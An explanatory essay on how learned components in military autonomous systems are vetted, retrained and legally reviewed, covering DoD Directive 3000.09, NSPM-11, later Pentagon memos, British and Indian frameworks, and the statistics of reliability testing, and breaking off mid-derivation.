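# Trustworthy autonomy in military systems: predictable behaviour, vetting and the people who retrain and update learned systems

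## What learned systems do in the military and what trusting them means

Military autonomy is the use of machines and software that carry out tasks for armed forces with little or no human direction while they run. Such systems steer drones, identify vehicles in video, sort intelligence, propose plans and, in some weapons, select targets. A growing share of this software consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Whether to rely on them in war depends on how well people can predict what they will do, what checks they pass before and after deployment, and whether there are enough qualified staff to retrain and retest them when conditions change.

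Learned systems could contribute to escalation even if none of the weapons involved were autonomous. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) describes decision-support systems that analyse intelligence and give commanders recommendations, and warns that a failure in one could lead adversaries to misread each other and escalate. Public argument, however, has mostly concerned weapons that choose their own targets, which diplomats have discussed at the United Nations since 2014.

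### From written rules to trained parameters

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A program for spotting tanks might have a rule that any object with tracks, a turret and a length of more than six metres is a tank. A reviewer can read that rule, object to it, and work out in advance what the program will do with a tracked excavator. But a camera delivers only millions of brightness values, and programmers have never got far in writing rules that identify tracks or a turret from those values.

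To build a learned component, people first collect images and label them by hand. Engineers then set up a long formula f(x, θ), called the model, which combines the brightness values x of an image with a large set of adjustable numbers θ, called the parameters, and returns a score for each possible label. The parameters start out more or less random. A training program runs the formula on the labelled images, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a file of numbers, often millions of them.

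The code that runs the finished model consists of multiplications and additions, and it would look much the same if the engineers had trained the model to tell cats from dogs. No line states what counts as a tank, so a reviewer who reads the code learns almost nothing about what the component will do with a particular image. The only way to find out is to run it on that image, and nobody can test it in advance on every image that a war will produce.

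In an imaginary case, an army flies a small drone with an onboard vehicle recogniser, which draws boxes around vehicles in the video and labels each one as a tank, a truck or a civilian car. Engineers trained it on images from June to September, and it did well in tests that summer. In January the drone flies over snow, and the enemy has started to cover its vehicles with white netting that appears in none of the training images. The recogniser's parameters haven't changed since summer. It still labels whatever it detects, sometimes with a high score, but more of the labels are wrong.

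Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The usual remedy is retraining. The unit sends back winter footage, people label it, and engineers retrain the model with the new images added, which changes its parameters. The new version may do well on white netting but get wrong some summer images that the old version got right. Engineers call each such case a regression, and since no line of code records what changed, they can find regressions only by testing. The new version therefore needs vetting again, which means all the checks a system must pass before use or after a change: testing, safety review, legal review and approval. Each step takes time and trained people, and meanwhile the drone either stays on the ground or flies with a recogniser that its operators know is out of date.

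### Where learned components sit and what the operator still does

Recognisers of roughly this kind are already in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the drones Ukraine used to strike airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the radio link and could use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets.

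Planning tools and assistants built on large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text that generate text in reply to a request) are further from the weapon. HCSS's *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), a note from a Dutch research institute, calls this technology immature and brittle in correctness, reliability and predictability. It adds that these limits may not matter much for some military uses, but call for care in weapons and the decision support that goes with them.

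Checking a planning tool also differs from checking a recogniser. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that when a model labels an enemy vehicle, someone can in principle verify the label, and engineers can retrain the model if it was wrong. Plans can't be checked this way, because a plan that failed may have been the best one available, and a plan that worked may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff, who directs research at the US Army War College, concludes that for plans and predictions, evaluators should assess whether the whole arrangement of people and machines adapts well enough to its surroundings. That may be right, but this kind of fit is much harder to write into a test than a percentage of correct labels, and most existing testing methods were made for components with right answers.

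A weapon can be autonomous without any learned component. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy drone arguably meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon. It has been able to find and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, and homing on a radar signal does not require a trained model. A learned system also need not be autonomous, since the recogniser in the example might only draw boxes for a person to look at.

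The most widely used categories come from a directive of the US Department of Defense (since 2025 also the Department of War; "the Pentagon" for short). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these categories depend on what the operator does rather than how sophisticated the machine is.

| Category | What the operator does | Common label |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Selects the individual target or the specific group of targets; the weapon engages only those | Human in the loop |
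| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Watches while the weapon selects and engages targets, and can halt it | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous weapon | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets without further intervention | Human out of the loop |

Strictly speaking, the second row is a subset of the third, because the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) counts supervised weapons as autonomous.

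The same machine can move between rows depending on how it is used. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out the whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. Just Security interprets this as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users run as a semi-autonomous one. The boundaries between rows are also unclear. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a particular formation of tanks, and the formation scatters before the drones arrive. The Pentagon's definitions don't settle whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks, or whether the commander would still have "selected" them.

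The weapon's level of autonomy makes a large difference to how much people must trust the recogniser. In a semi-autonomous weapon, a wrong label misleads a person, who has some chance of noticing the error. In a supervised weapon, the operator has to notice it in time to stop the attack. In a fully autonomous weapon, a wrong label can lead directly to a strike, within the limits on area, time and target type that people set before launch.

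### Reliability, predictability and understandability

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. The last three words carry a good deal of weight. Suppose testers try the recogniser on 1,000 images, 950 from summer and 50 with snow. It labels 931 of the summer images correctly (98 per cent) and 20 of the snow images (40 per cent). Overall it is right 951 times, and the test report gives its reliability as 95 per cent. (The numbers are invented, the arithmetic is general.) With p for the share of each condition in the test and r for the reliability in that condition, the overall figure is

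R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

In January the share of snow rises from 5 per cent to nearly 100, and R falls to about 40 per cent although nobody has changed the model. The white netting is a worse problem because it did not appear in the test, so its p was zero and its r is unknown, and estimating the other terms more carefully will not provide it.

Predictability is how well the people responsible for a system can foresee what it will do in the conditions in which they use it. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, also tie predictability to what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. A recogniser that is unreliable in snow is still fairly predictable to an officer who knows about the 40 per cent, and who can therefore keep the drone on the ground. An officer who knows only about the 95 per cent average would not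 foresee the failure. Averages also conceal whether errors are scattered or clustered. If wrong labels fell at random, a second look from another angle would usually correct them. But if they all fall on one type of truck under one type of netting, the second look is likely to give the same wrong label, and so is every other drone in the fleet with the same parameters.

Arthur Holland Michel (2020) adds a third property in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). In his account, people demand that military AI do what its users expect (predictability) and do so for intelligible reasons (understandability). A system can have one of these without the other. A unit may learn from long use that its recogniser makes mistakes at dusk but have no idea why. An engineer may understand that it fails in snow because the training images included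 no white ground, yet be unable to say which vehicles it will get wrong tomorrow.

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, draw on the earlier study to argue that both properties vary with the user's capacity to understand the system and with the operating environment, so no single measurement will work in every case. The engineer who trained the recogniser can anticipate errors that would baffle a conscript with two days' instruction. Understandability also matters after an attack, when investigators have to establish why the system acted as it did and whether the people in charge could reasonably have expected it.

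*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) argues that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways nobody can anticipate, because they need field data that match their development data, and war makes such data hard to collect. When UNIDIR released the study, Holland Michel called these failure modes "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" seems too strong for the snow, which any staff officer could have foreseen. It fits the netting better, since an enemy chose it because it would cause trouble. The distinction matters legally. Spazian and colleagues note that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically anticipate, but that knowing all such systems eventually fail might itself be a reason to expect harm.

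### Trust, trustworthiness and what a soldier can know

Trust is a person's attitude towards something they rely on, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing itself. A crew may therefore trust an untrustworthy recogniser or switch off a trustworthy one.

The most usable definition of trustworthiness comes from *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that works for the Pentagon. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and does nothing undesirable when people use it correctly, and to the extent that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly. Engineers tend to forget the last condition. Tate's example is a self-driving car that occasionally needs its driver to act decisively after hours of boredom. People are bad at that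 task, so the car is not trustworthy, however good its software is.

He uses "assured" as a separate term. A system is assured when the authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in specified contexts. He compares the present with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know what weight it would bear. Similarly, an army may have a good recogniser but no evidence to justify deploying it in winter.

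This is also why Tate rejects the common phrase "building in" trust. The commander who authorises the drone needs assurance, meaning evidence and an explicit argument based on it. The operator at the screen needs calibrated reliance, the habit of accepting the recogniser's labels when they are probably right and rejecting them when they are probably wrong. A good test report may satisfy the commander without helping the operator, who can still fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

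All of this treats trust as a matter of expected behaviour, which the academics Heather Roff and David Danks think is not enough for some weapons. *Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) separates trust based on predictability, which suits any artefact, from a deeper, interpersonal trust based on understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions. Their slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, call these "thin" and "thick" trust. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, but they need thick trust in one another, because battle keeps producing situations that no training covered, and it then helps to know why a comrade acts as well as what he did last time. Roff and Danks argue that a weapon that deserves to be called autonomous will also meet such situations and will not be predictable enough for thin trust. Soldiers have no way to form thick trust in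 it under current training and procurement, so more autonomy brings less trust.

The argument has a gap, which is nearly conceded in the slides. Such machines do not have human beliefs, desires or reasons, and these concepts may not apply to them at all, especially to those that learn. If so, it is unclear what thick trust in a weapon would be trust in. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, instead defines trust in AI as holding certain expectations of its behaviour, without reference to intentions or morality. It adds that performance alone does not produce trust and that command structures and leadership also have to change. The original claim is also limited to machines that respond to shifts in context and make plans beyond their immediate goal, which Roff and Danks thought were "probably near-future". A vehicle recogniser does neither, so thin trust is enough, if somebody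 can supply the evidence for it.

The objection is weaker against their practical proposals than against their theory. The slides list three, all of which may be needed: a development and purchasing process through which everyone comes to understand the weapon and its uses, training of the weapon with the full unit (in boot camp or on low-stakes missions), and a specialised soldier, the "handler", modelled on the people who work with military animals. A dog handler cannot read a dog's mind but has watched it long enough to know when its behaviour means something. Somebody who had worked with the drone's recogniser for half a year would know that it confuses fuel trucks with tanks when the sun is low, and would tell the commander.

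Retraining makes this harder than it is with dogs. A handler knows how the system behaves with one set of parameters, and an update can replace them overnight. The new version may no longer make the same errors with fuel trucks, but it may make others that nobody in the unit has seen. Unless the handler gets time with the new version before it flies, and a list of the cases where it differs from the old one, the half-year of experience may do harm, because the rest of the crew will keep trusting what the handler tells them.

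## What the vetting rules require

Suppose the army in the example puts its vehicle recogniser into a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target. The commander sets an area, a time limit and a type of vehicle before launch. The munition then finds and strikes targets without further human input, so it is an autonomous weapon. If the army is American, the main rules for approving it are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The department first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

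### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in battle. It leaves out unarmed platforms, mines, cyberspace capabilities and any system that isn't a weapon. The drone that previously carried the recogniser was unarmed, so the directive didn't cover it, even if an officer passed its labels straight to an artillery battery. Michael Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop in 2023 that other policies already governed cyber systems. It is less clear whether the directive covers software that helps to choose targets. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the Pentagon would need a new definition before it could treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

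Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. Under the directive, an operator can select an individual target or a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is only a class of targets, so the army can't avoid the approval by arguing that its commander "selected" the targets when he chose the model. A weapon that also has a mode in which an operator picks each target needs the same approval as one that is always autonomous.

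Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment;
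- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for example) against equipment.

These weapons still need testing, a legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying equipment. The programme should also document its reasons for claiming an exemption, once before formal development and again before fielding.

If the army changed its munition so that an operator had to tap each tank on a screen, the recogniser would no longer need the senior review, even with the same parameters. This exemption is reasonable if operators catch enough of the wrong labels. The directive requires training and a readable interface to help them, but the exemption applies even if nobody has measured how many errors they catch.

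### What the officials must see

Three officials must approve the munition before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. A working group of staff from the testing, legal, AI and other offices supports the officials.

The timing is a little less strict than it sounds, because engineers may well have trained and demonstrated a recogniser before formal development starts. That stage begins at "Milestone B" in a major programme and after a preliminary design review in other programmes. Fielding means operational use. Exercises and experiments don't count, but a prototype that a unit takes to war does, however the Pentagon bought it.

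| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Operator control | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its interface and the training allow this in practice |
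| Failure | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failure | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests that include enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

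At the first review, the army would also have to show that the munition's design keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intends. If the munition can't finish an attack within those limits, it must break off or request input from an operator. The officials must also check that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to non-targets, such as a bus on the same road as the tanks.

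Many of these rules address the recogniser's weaknesses described in the previous section. Tests must show that the weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. White netting is one such countermeasure, but the tests will cover it only if a tester thinks of it. Operators and commanders need training that covers the weapon's limitations in realistic conditions, which should include the 40 per cent figure for snow.

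The directive sets no numerical standard for reliability. It gives no basis for deciding whether a recogniser that is right 95 per cent of the time, or 99, is good enough. Its glossary defines "minimising" failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. Officials decide what is acceptable, using tests that are meant to be stricter where an error would do more harm. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and the Pentagon's test guidebooks give more detail on methods. There is a case for leaving the number out, since a munition over open sea and one over a suburb shouldn't have to meet the same standard. But it also means that outsiders can't tell from the directive how reliable an approved weapon is.

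The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is just as open to interpretation. It does not require a person to approve every strike, and a munition that nobody supervises after launch can meet the standard if the commander exercised enough judgement beforehand. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) made a similar complaint about the directive's key terms and called the revision an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

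The phrase has more content than its critics allow, but only if testing has told the commander where the recogniser fails.

Human Rights Watch also objected to the waiver. Any of the officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgency. Congress has since addressed such waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, whose title refers to notification of them. The section also deals with legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

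### When the recogniser changes

Suppose engineers retrain the recogniser for winter on images of snow and netting. The directive requires two new senior reviews if the new version differs substantially from the approved weapon in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, and the difference takes it outside what the officials approved.

It isn't clear whether this applies. Only the parameters θ in the formula f(x, θ) have changed, and the directive doesn't specify whether new parameters make a different algorithm. Snow is a new environment if the officials approved the weapon for summer, but not if they approved it for a whole region all year. Netting is a new countermeasure unless the original request mentioned camouflage. Much depends on how broadly the programme wrote that request, and a manager who expects frequent retraining has good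 reason to write it broadly.

Changes that stay within the approval still need testing. After the initial operational tests, every change to the system must go through appropriate checks to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The testers must identify any new operating states and other relevant changes. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can then require extra tests of each new state, or of the whole system if the ways it moves between states have changed.

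These provisions fit software with written rules better than they fit a learned component. A munition might have states for searching, tracking and diving. If a programmer adds a rule for breaking off an attack, testers can list the new state and test it. Retraining adds no state and leaves the rules for moving between states unchanged, but the munition may now respond to different vehicles. To find that out, testers would have to treat the new labels as one of the "other relevant changes" and rerun the old images as well as the new ones.

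The term "safety features" is similarly unclear. The time limit, the area limit and a command that aborts the attack are clearly safety features, and engineers can write all three by hand and check them after every update. It is less clear whether the ability to tell a fuel truck from a tank counts as a feature, because it is spread across millions of parameters, yet this is the ability that retraining can damage.

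The directive is stricter about speed. Before the weapon is fielded, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears in operation. For AI, the tests must also confirm that engineers can do this on new input data. The army must therefore be able to retrain its recogniser quickly and must test the changes, but no clause limits how many regressions the new version may have.

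### What the president ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster and followed the Pentagon's own "AI-first" strategy of January. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. By early December there was still no credible report of a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, although the Pentagon may have issued an update that reporters missed.

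Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, wrote soon after the signing that an update was already expected and that everything would depend on its content, which outsiders did not know (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

The assurance section of NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it for these properties. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the system's intended operating conditions. That would cover the recogniser over snow, and it seems to go further than the directive, which tests robustness against the design requirements. But the definition sets no minimum level of performance, so the level could be 90 per cent or 40 per cent.

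Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. The definition sets no time limit, so corrective action could mean aborting a munition's dive or grounding the fleet a day after a munition hit a bus. Directive 3000.09 is stricter about operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to step in before unacceptable damage occurs.

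NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system on which troops depend, or materially modify it, without the government's knowledge and approval. This may be the memorandum's most useful sentence on retraining, though commentators have read it mainly as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to lift contractual limits on how the military used its model. If a contractor owns the recogniser, it can't send out new parameters and tell the army later, as long as the change counts as material. The clause doesn't provide for anyone in government who could judge the new version before approving it.

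The staffing orders go some way towards that. Agencies must use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical AI staff. Within 120 days (by 3 October), officials were to start setting up a reserve of outside experts, develop a curriculum for people who use AI, and submit standard methods for testing and maintaining AI systems. NSPM-11 also calls for an AI test range if there is money for it. None of these provisions sets a number of posts or singles out the people who label footage and retest models after an update, so an agency could comply in full by hiring people to build new systems.

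Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency who contributed to the same commentary as Horowitz, is more positive about the assurance section. He calls it a precise standard, backed by plans for independent evaluation and the staff to run it, but adds that a standard's value depends on the means to verify it. He wants Congress to write the main elements into law.

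According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act on 10 June that would turn the directive's review process into law, add criteria for testing and create a register of failures and near misses. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds in the same year. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill it examined would also have the Pentagon share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. A register of near misses would be particularly valuable for learned components, which Holland Michel worries could fail in ways that nobody thinks to test for in advance.

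### Two newer rules on change

In the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon issued two narrower sets of rules that affect updates. The first is a memorandum that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September to get anti-drone weapons to troops faster. Once a system has passed a weapons safety review for a given configuration and use, the armed services may review it again only if a material change has created a new risk, according to the official announcement carried by *The St Kitts Nevis Observer*. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.

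According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memorandum also requires officials to reuse test results and approvals from other services, and to grant interim or conditional approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation. If they don't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office.

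Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" dated 5 November. In *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) describes changes only to which lawyers coordinate the work and receive completed reviews. She reports no change to the rule on repeated safety reviews.

For most equipment the rule makes sense. If the Army has established that a jammer is safe to operate next to a fuel depot, the Air Force gains little by studying the same question for months. The rule is harder to apply to learned components, because it takes testing to find out whether a change has created a new risk. Suppose a counter-drone gun uses a recogniser to tell drones from birds and light aircraft, and engineers retrain it to spot a new type of drone. The gun, its mount and the base it defends stay the same. Officials can review the gun again if they treat the new parameters as a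 new configuration, because the bar on repetition then doesn't apply. But if they treat the update as routine, they have to decide that it creates no new risk before they have the evidence to know.

The memorandum does not forbid testing, and a careful programme would test the new version anyway. But officials have an incentive to let a retrained model through on an old approval, because they have to account for any delay but have to account for reusing the approval only if something goes wrong. Many counter-drone weapons will also fall under the directive's exemption for operator-supervised defence of bases, so the three senior officials won't review them either.

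The second set of rules concerns software in general. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Development teams that use AI must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". The record becomes part of an evidence package, much like the parts lists that software suppliers already provide for their code.

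The army needs this kind of record for its recogniser. If the January version starts to mislabel fuel trucks, engineers will want to know which images it was trained on and which earlier parameter file to restore. However, the quoted sentence mainly concerns AI that helps people write or check code. A recogniser in a munition does neither, so the rule may not cover its training footage. But the rule's stated purpose is to make AI-driven components traceable, which suggests a wider reading, so programmes may apply it in different ways.

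Another part of the instruction clearly does apply to the recogniser. It requires Pentagon organisations to verify, before deploying any AI-enabled capability, that its performance benchmarks are good enough, and to monitor them continuously in operation. Monitoring is hard for a munition that destroys itself on impact, because somebody has to recover video from the flight and establish what the target was, which is often impossible in war.

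### Whether a programme office could follow the rules

A programme manager works from many directives. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) asked whether those directives contain usable instructions for a learned system. They examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, which is the Pentagon's standard procedure for buying software, and related instructions and guidance, all as they stood in November 2025.

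They invented a programme because real programme files are hard to obtain and outcomes take years to appear. Their "Targeting AI" combines optical images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and it runs on equipment in the field with poor communications. They also invented a flight planner with no learned component, which works out fuel-efficient routes for aircraft. For each programme, they worked through the documents that a team must produce in the planning phase and checked what guidance the rules gave on five subjects: data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, upkeep after fielding, and human oversight. They rated the guidance for the Targeting AI on each subject as explicit, partial or absent. The flight planner served as a control, since a gap that affected both programmes would not be specific to AI.

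Testing was the only subject with explicit guidance, and only because the Pentagon's AI office had published supplements. A team that read just the core instructions could miss them. The other four subjects had partial guidance. The existing rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner.

The finding on upkeep matters most for the recogniser. A government-wide memorandum on buying AI supports contract terms for monitoring after purchase, for rolling back a bad update and for standards that new versions must meet before deployment. But Lugo and Davis found no common test for drift (a decline in performance as conditions move away from the training data), no threshold at which a programme must retrain, and no clear trigger for seeking authorisation again. They worry that teams will treat a materially different model as an ordinary software update. A team can write its own triggers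 into a contract if it knows that it needs them.

They also found gaps in the rules on data, which are nearly as important. The rules require a programme to plan early for the rights it will need to use and modify the system, but they set no minimum standard for label quality and no rule for tracking dataset versions. An army might therefore own its winter footage and still be unable to retrain the system on it, because nobody knows who labelled it or how well. Without a record linking data, parameters and software, investigators may also be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a coding flaw, tampered data or a compromised model.

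The author with experience of defence purchasing assigned all the study's ratings alone, so there is no measure of whether a second expert would have agreed. The study covers only planning, not what teams do later. It doesn't list Directive 3000.09 among its principal documents, though the directive's clauses on testing changes would apply to a targeting weapon. It also predates the software instruction, whose requirement to monitor benchmarks fills part of the gap, but neither the directive nor the instruction provides the missing thresholds. I would put more weight on the comparison between the two invented programmes than on any single rating, because it shows that the same paperwork can be adequate for a route planner but leave a recogniser's upkeep to local judgement.

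### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of both purchases and modifications under the Pentagon's own policies.

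Reviewers of an artillery shell consider its accuracy, its fragments and its intended use, among other things. They ask, for example, whether soldiers can direct it at a military target or whether it would strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. The answer will still hold next year because the shell's relevant properties will be the same.

For the loitering munition, the answer depends heavily on the parameters. Suppose, using invented figures, that the summer recogniser labels 1 civilian bus in 1,000 as a military truck, and the lawyers accept this on condition that units keep the munition away from towns. After the winter retraining, the recogniser does much better on netting and its average score rises, but it also labels 1 snow-covered bus in 50 as a truck. The legal opinion on file still relies on the old error rate, which is 20 times too low for snow-covered buses.

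Article 36 doesn't specify how much change makes a weapon new. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to review a weapon again if they modify it. That is sound advice for a shell with a new fuse, but if engineers retrain a recogniser every week, each review would still be unfinished when the next version was ready, even if it took only the 10 days that Hegseth allows for counter-drone weapons.

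One solution would be for lawyers to review the retraining process as well as the weapon. They could approve a set of limits, for instance that no new version may mislabel more than 1 bus in 500 in any season, and engineers could then release any version that passes without a new legal opinion. This seems the most practical arrangement to me, but it leaves part of the legal judgement to the engineers who maintain the test set. If the test set had included no snow-covered buses, the winter version would have passed.

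Some systems could go further and adjust their own parameters while in use, which would leave no fixed version to review. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls on states to use processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that learn by themselves or update continuously.

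The declaration's wording is very close to that of Directive 3000.09 and has the same weakness. It protects the labels less well than the hand-written limits on time and area, which learning in the field probably wouldn't change. It is also less strict, because the directive requires testing after changes, whereas the declaration offers monitoring as an example, and monitoring finds a fault only once the faulty system is in use. The declaration isn't legally binding, so a state can ignore the clause without breaking the law. Its value is mainly that the governments that endorsed it have publicly accepted that a system's approval can become outdated.

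### Who signs off in Britain and India

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), on "dependable" AI. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional development site, version 1.1 is dated 13 November 2024 and its standard is "appropriate human oversight". That sounds no more exact than the American phrase.

In Britain, senior leaders across the defence ministry appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who are accountable for how their organisations apply the ministry's ethical principles to AI. The rules cover a system's life from planning to use. Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, so treaty law requires an Article 36 review of a new weapon.

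Having a standing officer could matter for the retrained recogniser, because that officer is still in post when the winter version arrives and can be asked about it. In the American system, three officials review a weapon on two dates, and an update that stays within their approval never comes back to them. But an officer with a large portfolio may look at each project less closely than the American officials look at a single weapon, and appointing someone doesn't ensure that they will know when a model has changed enough to matter.

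India's armed forces launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework in October 2024. It gives developers and evaluators criteria for judging a system against five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. An evaluator could use these criteria to decide what to examine in the recogniser. But the criteria are not by themselves an approval procedure with senior officials and fixed dates, like the one in Directive 3000.09, so the decision to field a weapon or a new version of it has to be made elsewhere in the Indian system. India is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 doesn't supply that step either.

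An army could reasonably want all three: criteria like India's, a standing officer like Britain's, and senior approval before a weapon is first used in war.

### How often anyone has used the rules

Directive 3000.09 had been in force for about a decade before its 2023 revision. *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop, during preparations for the revision, that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the complete review. An innocent explanation is that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one. Programmes may also have kept their weapons semi-autonomous because the review looked forbidding, or described them as semi-autonomous when they were somewhat more autonomous than that. The absence of reviews is consistent with all three explanations.

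The revision was partly meant to make the procedure easier to follow. Breaking Defense reported that the revision turned a vague review into one a programme could complete, with a flowchart and a working group, and added no major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought its purpose was to let commanders and project managers go ahead. If he was right, there should have been reviews since 2023.

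Outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon follows these rules. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) described it in June as still largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the conditions in which a recogniser fails would help an enemy. But the Pentagon could still publish how many weapons it has reviewed, how many it has rejected and how often it has granted a waiver.

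Without such figures, the directive is good evidence of what the Pentagon demands but almost no evidence of what its programmes do. The two can differ. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that in October 2026 congressional auditors found that projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI.

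## What theory says tests can prove

Directive 3000.09 sets no figure for reliability. If the officials chose one for the loitering munition, say 99 per cent, the army would have to work out how many successful trials would show that the munition reaches it. Simple algebra gives the number, but under assumptions that a learned component in a war rarely meets.

### How many trials without a failure

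Let R be the munition's reliability in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n succeed is Rⁿ. A munition with a reliability of 90 per cent has about a 35 per cent chance of getting through 10 trials without a failure, so 10 successes prove little. Its chance of getting through 29 is only 4.7 per cent, and a less reliable munition's chance is even lower. If testers see 29 successes in 29 trials, either the munition is more than 90 per cent reliable or they have seen a result that had less than a 1 in 20 chance of happening.

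Testers decide beforehand how much risk of such luck they will tolerate. At a confidence C of 95 per cent, a munition that is no better than R has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. They need the smallest n for which Rⁿ is no greater than 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

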